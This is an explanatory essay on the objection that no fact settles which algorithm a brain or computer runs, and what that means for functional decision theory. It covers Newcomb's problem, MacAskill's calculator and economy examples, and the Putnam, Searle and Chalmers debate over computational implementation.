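# Which algorithm is an agent running? The indeterminacy objection to functional decision theory

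## What does functional decision theory ask an agent to imagine?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent treats its own decision-making as a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results if it occurred everywhere the function is computed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a replacement for the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Critics object that no fact settles which function or algorithm a brain or a computer computes, and that FDT therefore gives no definite advice. How much this would undermine FDT depends on where the theory relies on such a fact.

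### Three theories and two problems

Under all three theories, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use.

- CDT: choose the act whose causal effects are best.
- EDT: choose the act that, once learned of, would make one expect the best outcome.
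- FDT: choose the output of one's decision function that would have the best results wherever anything computes that function.

A decision function maps an agent's beliefs, goals and observations to an action. In most everyday choices the three theories agree, because the act causes whatever is correlated with it. They disagree when something is correlated with the agent's decision but not caused by it.

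Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and a twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs, with dollars standing in for how much the agent values each outcome, are these:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
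| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that nothing done in one room affects the other and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so it defects. The twin reasons identically, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates, because learning that it had cooperated would be excellent evidence that the twin had too. An FDT agent also cooperates, but it does so by treating its reasoning as a function that both prisoners compute and asking what that function should output. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000. If the output is "defect", both defect and the agent gets $1,000. The agent excludes the other two cells of the table, since one function cannot give two outputs for the same input.

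Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, has the same structure. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time studies the agent and then prepares two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to take both. The predictor leaves, and the agent then chooses whether to take only the opaque box or both.

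For EDT, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full conditional on taking one box, which gives an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, evidently a slip; *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) gives the correct figure.

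The box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so under CDT the choice does not change the probability *p* that it is full. Taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both, and because a good predictor predicts this, CDT agents usually leave with $1,000.

FDT calculates the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so it takes one box. The agent imagines its decision function outputting "one box". Because the predictor has modelled that function, in the imagined world it has very probably filled the opaque box.

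Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sides with CDT but notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus on which answer is right.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to distinguish FDT from EDT, which it has resembled so far. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares later call the case "badly confused" and keep it for its historical role, but much of the theory depends on the contrast they draw from it. A predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what the agent will do, while a lesion does not. FDT agents are therefore supposed to imagine that the prediction changes with their decision but the lesion does not.

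### Two calculators and a coincidence of colour

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the agent and the predictor subjunctive dependence. By their definition, when two physical systems are "computing the same function", the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with pocket calculators. Suppose two calculators are both working out 6288+1048, and one displays 7336. An observer can be fairly sure that the other will too. The inference is not perfect, since a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit or the observer might have misread the display. Similarly, an imperfect predictor weakens the dependence without removing it. The calculators may differ in design and need not share a history. If humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe each discovered arithmetic and built a calculator, the two displays would still match.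 Yudkowsky and Soares use this last case to argue that the dependence does not always come from a common cause.

A coincidental correlation, such as a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both being pink, does not create subjunctive dependence. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. An FDT agent therefore ignores such correlations when weighing options. Subjunctive dependence includes ordinary causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

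Newcomb's predictor fits the definition less neatly than the twin does. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor contains an accurate representation of the agent's decision function rather than literally implementing it, so the agent has a kind of twin inside the predictor's mind. The representation might be a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper.

A good record is not enough by itself, though, because it doesn't show how the predictor makes its predictions, which also matters in FDT. A manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares's later restatement of the theory with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, includes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on the agent's decision function.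 The same reasoning presumably applies to some of the predictors that Neal thinks someone could build today, which would sort people into statistical categories using facts such as age, school grades and place of birth.

### Function, algorithm, program

The calculators also help distinguish some terms that writers on FDT often use interchangeably. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition, for example, pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336, but it doesn't specify how to calculate the sum.

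An algorithm is a step-by-step way of computing a function. To add 6,288 and 1,048, one algorithm works through the columns from the right, first adding 8 and 8 to get 16, then writing 6 and carrying 1. Another starts at 6,288 and counts up by one 1,048 times. Both compute the same function. A program is one written version of an algorithm, so the column method could be written as one program in Python and another in a particular chip's machine code. A physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries out that computation. A chip can implement the column method, and so can a clerk with a pencil.

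Yudkowsky and Soares define the relation in terms of functions. A calculator that adds in columns and one that counts upwards would both depend on addition, which fits their remark that the design may differ. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also define the relation through "multiple implementations of the same mathematical function". But the explanations in the article's earlier versions rely on the word "algorithm". Soares and Levinstein (2017), in a workshop paper of the same title, tell the agent to think of itself as an instance of a decision algorithm, and sum up the theory with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They describe the twin as "running (a close approximation of) my algorithm", and later refer to copies of the same program. Topper writes of an "algorithm (or process, function, etc.)".

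This looseness doesn't matter in the standard examples, because a perfect copy shares its original's function, algorithm and program, so the advice is the same whichever word one uses. It would matter for two agents who share a function but not an algorithm, or who are merely similar, and how similar they must be is a separate question. Soares and Levinstein concede that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and that no full one exists.

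The story behind the title of *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows another difficulty with the definition. Death has predicted whether a person will stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the predicted city. FDT recommends staying and saving the dollar, since Death's location varies with the decision. In a version where the person can also buy a random coin, the workshop paper has Death run a copy or near copy of the person's decision procedure. The later manuscript allows that Death may instead look up the answer in an appointment book, and claims that if the book is reliable, the entry still depends on the person's algorithm. But a written entry does not compute anything, so this kind of dependence is broader than two systems computing the same function. It also fits poorly with the eye-colour case, where a reliable record was not enough. A note in the manuscript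 accepts that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm.

### The rule, and who draws the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a formal rule using a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An agent's model of a situation consists of a probability distribution *P* over the relevant variables and a graph *G*. Each node in the graph is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Pearl's *do* operator sets a node to a chosen value, updates every node that can be reached from it by following the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged.

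Write *V* for the value of the outcome, *x* for what the agent has observed and E for expected value. Each theory then picks the action *a* that makes one of these quantities largest:

- EDT: E(*V* | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | *do*(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | *do*("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

EDT treats the act as evidence. CDT intervenes on the act in the agent's model, and FDT intervenes one step further back, on the node for the output of the decision function. The quotation marks (underlining in the original) show that this node is a variable in the agent's model. It stands for the answer the procedure will give, and the agent can use it without yet knowing that answer. The node's name includes the inputs, so an agent who has seen something different intervenes on a different node.

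In Newcomb's problem, the FDT graph has an arrow from this node to the act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents together determine the payoff. Setting the node to "one box" therefore affects both the act and the prediction. A CDT agent sets only the act, which has no arrow to the prediction, so the contents of the box stay the same.

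A function's output on a given input is fixed, in the way that 6288+1048 is fixed. If the function in fact returns "one box", then no possible world exists in which it returns "two boxes" on the same input. To weigh two-boxing, the agent therefore has to consider a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part could not be true. It asks what would happen if this very process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if it used a different process. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the second question as a way to avoid counterpossibles, but find that it raises the same problem, because to keep predictions in line with acts, the agent would have to imagine every predictor of its actual function behaving as though that function had given some other output.

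Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. Schwarz is less comfortable with such reasoning in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that grew out of refereeing their paper for a philosophy journal. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT recommended two boxes where it in fact recommends one, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars. Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose something possible instead, such as being the kind of agent who takes two boxes. The comparison with unproved conjectures seems weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares need, because a mathematician does not know whether the conjecture is false, whereas their model FDT agent is nearly certain of one-boxing while imagining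 the alternative.

The formal rule avoids the problem by never deriving the consequences of the false supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares first write down an operator that would make a logical sentence true and update everything else to match, but they admit that it is not clear how to define one. They instead require the graph as an input, with arrows that already specify what changes when the node changes.

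The agent is supposed to supply that graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say that *P* and *G* describe an agent's model of the situation, and that they test the theories only on agents whose models are accurate. For the textbook cases, they draw the graphs themselves. An agent unsure which graph is right can spread probability over several and average the results, as a note in the manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes. But no one has supplied a method for finding the right graph in a new case. CDT has one for its causal arrows, since Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call the corresponding task for subjunctive dependence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Three years later, Topper knew of no way to detect such dependencies from raw data.

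### The arrow that needs a fact

Once the graph is in place, FDT's recommendation can be calculated, and in the twin dilemma a single arrow can change it. If arrows run from the function node to both prisoners' acts, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so FDT recommends cooperating. If the arrow to the twin's act is removed and nothing else changes, the twin cooperates with some fixed probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so FDT recommends defecting, as CDT does.

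By the definition of subjunctive dependence, that arrow means that the twin's brain computes the same function as the agent's, so the theory needs a fact about what a physical system computes. The arrow to the agent's own act also requires such a fact, because it means that this function, and not some other, produces the act. In the thought experiments, we know that the two brains compute the same function because the agents are described as twins. Outside a thought experiment, someone would have to examine two brains, or a brain and a machine, and determine whether they compute the same function.

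Schwarz gives an example in which he says FDT agents lead worse lives than CDT agents. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So FDT tells him to have children. This recommendation depends on whether his brain and his father's compute the same function. If they do not, imagining a different output for his own function does not change his father's choice, and FDT no longer tells him to have children.

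Yudkowsky and Soares say little about what would make such a claim true. In a footnote to their definition, they explain that they speak of decision-makers implementing a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that they could instead say the decision-makers depend on each other. They state their "agnosticism about the metaphysical status of computations, universals, logical objects, etc." A little later they add that they are not interested in the particular method an agent uses to identify dependencies, and can "for the moment bracket the question."

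The footnote's agnosticism about the metaphysical status of computations concerns only whether functions exist as objects in their own right. Somebody who denies that they do can still hold that two pocket calculators add and that a thermometer does not. The graph requires claims of this kind, about which systems compute which functions. Rewording the theory in terms of mutual dependence does not remove that requirement, because something still has to make the twin, but not the lesion or the pink calculator, a system that varies with the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the question of method, provided that the agent imagines changes in all the things that subjunctively depend on its decision and in nothing else. This condition presupposes that there is a definite set of such things for a method to find.

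## Why do critics say there is no fact about which algorithm is running?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how someone chooses to interpret them, so there is no fact about which things vary with an FDT agent's decision. He makes this argument in one section of a long forum post, using his own example of two calculators.

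### A calculator with its signs reversed

One of MacAskill's calculators is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign land and is identical, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator shows 7336 and the foreign one shows −7336.

If the foreign sign means what a minus sign usually means, the two calculators are running different algorithms, because the foreign one calculates the sum and then outputs its negative. But if people in that country use the sign to mark a positive result and its absence to mark a negative one, both calculators have given the same answer in different notations. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes and two ways of reading them, with no deeper fact about whether the algorithms are "really" the same. Although he writes about algorithms, the problem also arises for functions, because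 the two readings assign different outputs to the same inputs.

His argument from the calculators to FDT runs as follows:

1. FDT's advice to someone facing a predictor depends on whether the predictor runs that person's algorithm, or a representation of it.
2. Whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on what their inputs and outputs stand for.
3. Nothing about the processes settles what their inputs and outputs stand for.
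4. A predictor's simulation of an agent is a physical process like any other, so the same holds for it.
5. Whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of reading, and so does FDT's advice.

The conclusion covers even a predictor that simulates the agent in full, which ought to be the easiest case for FDT.

### Newcomb's problem under two readings

Suppose the predictor's simulation ends by lighting either a green lamp or a red one, and the predictor puts the million in the opaque box if the lamp is green. On one reading, green stands for "one box" and red for "two boxes", and the simulation computes the agent's function. On the other reading the labels are the other way round. The simulation then answers "two boxes" nearly every time the agent takes one, so it computes some other function. Both readings fit the same machine, the same 99% record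 and the same money in the box. FDT values the agent's options differently under each:

| | Predictor counts as computing the agent's function | Predictor does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Better choice | one box, by $979,000 | both boxes, by $1,000 |

The right-hand column shows CDT's calculation, where *p* is again the probability that the opaque box is full. As Neal points out, choosing an act is the same as choosing a function's output when the function has only one relevant instance.

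MacAskill claims that neither column is right. If the agent were only unsure which column was right, it could average them, weighting each by its probability. One-boxing has so much more to gain that it would have the higher expected payoff as long as the agent gave the left-hand column a probability above 1 in 980. But if neither column is right, the agent has nothing to assign a probability to, and would need some other reason to give one column more weight.

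### Where a defender could resist

The right-hand column assumes that if the predictor computes a different function, its prediction does not depend on the agent's decision. A defender of FDT could reject that assumption and therefore the first step of the argument. Replies that call the two calculators one algorithm with different labels do roughly this. MacAskill anticipates this response and says he believes the same problem would affect any account of when two algorithms are similar, or of when the output of one depends on the output of another. He gives no separate argument for this, and the calculator example does not obviously provide one.

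The third step can also be challenged. In the calculator story, the way people in the foreign country use the sign settles what it means, and this is a fact even though it lies outside the calculator. MacAskill therefore has to hold either that usage does not count or that nothing like it exists in the cases FDT is about. A brain's states have no users to give them a notation. A predictor might have a notation for its lamps, but letting that notation decide would be awkward. If the predictor called the red lamp "one box" while still filling the box on green, FDT would recommend taking both boxes because of a label that has no effect on the money.

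A defender could also insist on one convention for the whole machine. MacAskill's second reading reverses the meaning of the sign on the display but not on the keys. If it were reversed on both, someone who keyed in 6288 and 1048 would have entered two negative numbers, whose sum is −7336. The foreign calculator would display −7336, which under the reversed convention means *plus* 7336. So as long as the keys and display follow the same convention, whichever it is, the foreign calculator gives the negative of the sum and the ordinary calculator gives the sum. By this rule, the two calculators compute different functions. The rule would not help with Newcomb's problem, where the inputs are facts about boxes and the outputs are choices, because someone can swap the labels on the lamps without changing the inputs.

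The argument from calculators to agents is weaker when the agents are physically identical. MacAskill's calculators differ physically, but a psychological twin could be an atom-for-atom duplicate. Any single way of interpreting both brains would then find the same function in each. To dispute that they run the same function, a critic has to interpret two identical brains by two different codes. MacAskill's example allows this, since a mark can mean different things in different countries, but it seems much less natural than his two readings of the minus sign. This reply doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, because a computer simulation is not a physical duplicate of the brain it simulates.

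Denying that there are facts about computation also causes problems outside decision theory, as Abram Demski, who works on theories similar to FDT, points out in comments under MacAskill's post. Demski thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on which computation is running in it, so he needs such facts whether or not FDT does. Anyone who explains minds in terms of computation needs them too. This gives such people a reason to hope that the facts exist, but it does not show that they do, and it does not apply to someone who rejects computational theories of mind.

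### Too many algorithms

MacAskill says the best answer to his objection would be a compelling account of when two physical processes run the same algorithm, but he argues that the existing accounts would probably create a different problem for FDT. He says most of them count a process as running an algorithm if some mapping exists from its physical states to the algorithm's states. Many such mappings are usually available, so very many processes would be running very many algorithms at once. This worry goes back to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle.

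His example is the US economy. Suppose the physical process underlying some part of it happens to be isomorphic to an FDT agent's algorithm, meaning that a reversible relabelling would turn the behaviour of one into that of the other. When the agent imagines its function giving a different output, it then also has to imagine a different economy.

As an invented example, suppose that part of the economy is heading for either a boom or a slump, and that the boom would be worth $2,000,000 more to the agent. If the mapping pairs the boom with "two boxes" and the slump with "one box", taking both boxes comes to $2,011,000 and taking one comes to $990,000. FDT would then recommend taking both, even though the predictor has modelled the agent accurately and the agent's choice doesn't affect the economy. A mapping that paired the boom with "one box" would restore the usual advice to take one box.

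Yudkowsky and Soares cannot easily dismiss the match as a coincidence. They dismissed the shared colour of two pink calculators that way, but a calculator's colour is not something it computes. They also cannot exclude the economy for lacking a historical connection with the agent's brain, since they count human and alien calculators as dependent even though those have no such connection.

This charge relies on a definite but very generous standard for running an algorithm, under which the predictor runs the agent's algorithm and so do many other things. That is close to the opposite of claiming that nothing settles how to read a physical process, so FDT's defenders don't face both problems at once. They face the problem about calculators if they have no account of what it takes to run an algorithm, and the problem about the economy if they adopt a generous one.

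A stricter account would avoid the problem if it counted the predictor, but not the economy, as running the agent's algorithm. MacAskill says that "almost all" accounts have the problem, which leaves room for exceptions. His example is also hypothetical, since he does not show that any part of the economy actually matches anyone's decision-making. Demski still takes it seriously. He agrees that a successful account must not have this consequence and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding one.

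### Impossible suppositions

Critics often raise the calculator example along with a different complaint, that FDT asks an agent to imagine its function giving an output it could not have given.

Besides the worry that anything follows from a falsehood, Schwarz supports this complaint with two arguments. First, an agent who imagines the different output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function does not have that output. The agent's probabilities then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is itself certain. Second, when an agent imagines FDT giving a different answer to one problem, it is unclear whether the agent can assume that FDT's answers to all other problems stay the same. If the agent can't assume this, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation.

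Schwarz's difficulties do not depend on what brains or computers compute. They would remain even if every physical system computed one definite function and we knew which one, whereas MacAskill's objection would then be fully answered.

The separation also works in the other direction. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid the impossible supposition by reading "my decision algorithm" differently. The number of planets in the solar system could have been seven, although the number eight could not have been seven. Similarly, "my decision algorithm outputs two boxes" describes a possible situation if it means that the agent has a different algorithm that outputs two boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares had worried that the agent would then have to imagine every predictor adjusting to match. Kocurek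 treats the algorithm as something like a common cause of the decision and the prediction, so a predictor with a reliable indicator of how the algorithm behaves would have predicted differently.

Kocurek thinks this reading suits nearly all human agents, because people are rarely certain which algorithm they use. It suits an artificial agent less well if the agent can inspect its own source code and is sure it would be running that code whatever the code recommended. Such an agent has to suppose something impossible. Kocurek suggests that it can do this by reinterpreting the terms of the supposition, much as a person can work out what would be true if a word had a different meaning.

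This may well answer Schwarz. But on either reading, Kocurek's formula contains a term for the function that represents the agent's algorithm. The proposal assumes that such a function exists in each possible situation, which MacAskill denies. Kocurek remarks in passing that FDT's proponents say little about what it means to employ a decision algorithm. For the paper's purposes, Kocurek treats algorithms as rules that capture how an agent is disposed to decide.

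A commenter on the 2026 forum post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* estimates that solving only the problem of impossible suppositions would reduce FDT to "Self-FDT", a theory whose followers reliably cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, down to the source code. Extending cooperation further would require a test of whether two different agents are similar enough.

### Sharp lines

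MacAskill separates the calculator example from another objection, which is about sudden changes in FDT's advice. He imagines a physical process, S, that influences both whether people tend to take one box and whether the opaque box contains money. If S does this directly, as the smoking lesion causes both smoking and cancer, FDT says to take both boxes. But suppose someone looks at S, sees that it will make a certain person take one box, and so puts money in the opaque box. FDT's supporters will presumably now say to take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that this intermediary should matter so much. He adds that one could make S more complicated and more like an agent in tiny steps, and that at some step FDT's advice would have to flip.

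Demski and another commenter reply that advice changes abruptly under every theory that tells people to choose the best option. If the price of one hotel gradually rises above another's, a traveller will at some point switch. This seems right, but the two hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches. In MacAskill's sequence, taking one box might go from being $1,000 worse to being $979,000 better in a single small step. The comparison with hotels works only if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent gradually becomes more confident that S contains a predictor. The agent would then switch at the probability of 1 in 980 calculated above, where the two choices are equally good.

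Both parties to that dispute treat FDT as giving definite advice on each side of the line. If the argument from the calculators succeeds, FDT gives no definite advice on either side, even when the predictor runs a flawless simulation. Replies about hotels don't answer this argument, because critics doubt that there is a fact about which algorithm is running, and nobody doubts that a hotel has a price.

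MacAskill also objects that many predictors would not be running the agent's algorithm on any natural reading. One might simply know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, as it does with the predictor who looks only at eye colour, and MacAskill thinks this removes much of FDT's original appeal. Some of FDT's defenders accept the recommendation and deny that it is a problem. Here too, both sides assume there is a fact about whose algorithm the predictor is running.

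### The case restated in 2026

In June 2026, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the argument in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay quotes MacAskill's passages on the calculators and the economy at length, and adds a puzzle about a psychologically identical twin who chooses differently. Its main addition concerns algorithms that are similar but not the same.

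A realistic predictor will not be running exactly the agent's algorithm, even if its predictions are reliable. Applying FDT then requires knowing whether the predictor's algorithm would also have given a different output if the agent's had. Bentham's Bulldog asks the same question about two brothers, and about two successive versions of the AI model Claude, and thinks there is plainly no answer. On this argument, FDT gives no recommendation in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. MacAskill's calculators are meant to extend the objection to exact simulations, so the two arguments together cover more cases than either does alone.

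The essay then considers an obvious repair, which is to rely on statistical evidence instead of deciding whose algorithm resembles whose. It argues that this would turn FDT into a version of EDT. Under the repair, the agent compares how much money it should expect to have if it learned that its algorithm outputs "one box" with how much it should expect if it learned that the output is "two boxes". Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and that the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that one's algorithm takes one box would be good evidence of having the favourable version of the gene, so the repaired theory recommends taking one box. For the same reason, it recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem. FDT was supposed to differ from EDT in these cases.

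A narrower repair would let the agent's choice count as evidence only about the outputs of other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog responds with a version of the problem in which the lesion itself is harmless, but some algorithm checks whether a person has it and, if so, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. That algorithm's output is correlated with the agent's, so under this repair the agent should still refrain from smoking, which is not what FDT's supporters want.

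This is a good argument against substituting correlation for the missing fact. FDT has to ignore some correlations and respect others, and the strength of a correlation alone doesn't determine which it should do. In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog makes an exception for two algorithms whose outputs always match.

The essay concludes more broadly that there is "literally no situation" in which anyone can derive FDT's advice. That seems too strong. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella usually has no predictor or copy to worry about, and FDT then agrees with CDT whichever algorithm we take the person's brain to be running. The two theories could differ only in a case like the economy example, which would require a part of the world that really did match the person's algorithm and whose behaviour affected the outcome.

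The verdict also draws on several problems, and replies to the essay have addressed different ones. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a defence of FDT, takes the first argument to be about impossible suppositions and leaves it to people who know that research. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), by a self-described "just barely" published decision theorist, accepts that FDT may be under-defined and tries to build well-defined variants that would achieve the same aims.

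Bentham's Bulldog rules out correlation as a measure of similarity, along with irrelevant resemblances such as two people making similar jokes. The essay then treats it as obvious that nothing suitable is left, without giving a comparable argument against every other measure. One candidate it does not discuss is the causal organisation inside the two systems, meaning which internal states lead to which others. A commenter on the essay proposed using an account of this kind, by the philosopher David Chalmers, to tell whether two physical systems implement the same algorithm.

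## Can every object be said to run every program?

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, set out such an account in answer to an argument that would make MacAskill's problem about the US economy much worse. Hilary Putnam, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. Philosophers call this a triviality argument because it would make any claim that an object runs a program trivially true. If Putnam were right, an FDT agent would share its decision function with every rock and wall as well as with its twin.

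### The mapping account

Putnam's proof relies on the mapping account, the permissive standard MacAskill had in mind, on which a system implements a computation if there is a suitable mapping between their states. *Computation in Context* (2024) gives a precise version. Suppose a mapping pairs the physical state *p* with the computational state *m*, and the computation's rules lead from *m* to *n*. To implement the computation, the system must go into a physical state paired with *n* whenever it is in *p*.

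For example, if we pair a pendulum's left-hand position with state A and its right-hand position with state B, the pendulum implements a machine that alternates between A and B.

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, sees two attractions in this view: it is clear, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. A suitable mapping exists or doesn't, whether or not anybody has looked for one. FDT needs facts of this kind, which hold even if nobody has examined the twin's brain. But suitable mappings are far more common than the pendulum example suggests.

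### Putnam's rock

A finite-state automaton has a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. The simplest kind takes no input and gives no output. Putnam chose one that alternates between two states, A and B, and argued that any object implements it over any period, such as the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. The argument works in the same way over four minutes:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. It looks unchanging, but its atoms vibrate, and radiation and gravity from changing things around it keep affecting it.
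2. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection *r*1. Do the same for the other three minutes to get *r*2, *r*3 and *r*4. Since no total state recurs, the collections do not overlap.
3. Define a new physical state *a* as "in *r*1 or *r*3", and another, *b*, as "in *r*2 or *r*4". Over the four minutes the rock is in *a*, then *b*, then *a*, then *b*.
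4. Pair *a* with A and *b* with B. The rock's transitions now match the machine's.

The same rock also implements other machines over the same four minutes. Take one that goes from A to B to C and then stays in C. We only have to group the collections differently, so that *r*3 and *r*4 together make up the physical state paired with C:

| Minute | Rock | Alternating machine | Machine that stops at C |
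|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r*1 | A | A |
| 2 | *r*2 | B | B |
| 3 | *r*3 | A | C |
| 4 | *r*4 | B | C |

These groupings rely only on the fact that the rock's state keeps changing, so the same procedure works for any other inputless automaton and any other object whose states do not recur. Chalmers accepts the first premise, that an object's states do not recur, for the sake of argument, but notes that outside influences might sometimes cancel out and let an object return to an earlier state.

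One objection is that "in *r*1 or *r*3" is not a real physical state, because the two collections may have nothing in common. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, since there seems to be no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude only the states that should be excluded. Sprevak adds that legitimate states also group together very different arrangements. Many arrangements of molecules give a rock the same thermal energy, and one computational state of a desktop computer can correspond to electrical signals in many different components.

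### Searle's wall

John Searle (2002) reached a similar conclusion with a much shorter argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a presidential address first published in 1990, he claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

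Searle does not prove that the pattern exists. Sprevak fills in the reasoning by noting that a typical wall contains more than 10<sup>25</sup> moving atoms, so it would be surprising if no pattern in their activity matched. A sceptic could still reasonably ask to see the pattern, and the reasoning seems to apply only to large objects. Putnam's argument avoids both problems because it constructs the mapping and also works for small objects.

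The two philosophers also draw different conclusions. Putnam concluded that computation cannot explain the mind, since every object has the computational structure that was supposed to make minds special. Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation, perhaps one that mentions causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks this would leave a deeper problem, that physical states are computational only relative to someone who interprets them. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, whereas a carburettor could not be made out of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect.

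Putnam's conclusion corresponds to MacAskill's problem about the economy, and Searle's corresponds to MacAskill's problem about the calculators. An answer to Putnam may therefore not answer Searle.

### What the rock would have done

The most common reply to Putnam is that a system implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in situations that never arose. A calculator that has only ever worked out 6288+1048 counts as adding only if it would have shown 5 for 2+3. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that computers are useful because they are reliable in this way.

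Chalmers makes this requirement part of the definition of implementation. If the automaton's rules take state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a state paired with A, however it got there, it must go into a state paired with B. This must hold for every transition in the rules, including those that do not occur on a particular occasion. Putnam's rock fails to meet this definition in two ways.

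First, the transitions that did occur were not reliable. If one more photon had hit the rock, or if the rock had been very slightly warmer, it would have gone through a different sequence of states, which Putnam's groupings don't cover. Putnam argued that each state determined the next, because an all-knowing observer could have worked out what followed. But the observer would also have needed to know the outside influences on the rock during the following minute, and Chalmers objects that this information is not part of the earlier state.

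Second, some transitions have no counterpart in the rock. Suppose the alternating machine has two more states, C and D, which alternate with each other but which it never reaches from A or B. Nothing in the rock corresponds to C or D. Putnam has matched one run of the machine, which Chalmers calls a trace, and many machines can share a trace.

Putnam anticipated the related objection that the rock might have gone into *b* even if it had not been in *a*. He replied that such claims depend on how similar various possible worlds are to the actual one, which is too vague to be useful. Chalmers does not need to compare worlds, because he requires only that the transition be lawful, in the way that two masses attract each other under all circumstances and not just between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

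The philosopher Jack Copeland made a similar diagnosis of Searle's wall. To label the wall's states as states of WordStar, someone first has to record a real computer running the program and then copy the record onto the wall. The labels are assigned afterwards, apply only to the recorded period and don't show what the wall would do with different input. Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?* (1998), tries to avoid this problem by treating whatever happens at an object's boundary as its input and fixing the labelling rule in advance. But the rule is defined for only one string of inputs, and Scheutz says the requirement about other cases is therefore "vacuously satisfied". This seems to support Chalmers, because an adder must be able to give the right answer even for sums that nobody enters.

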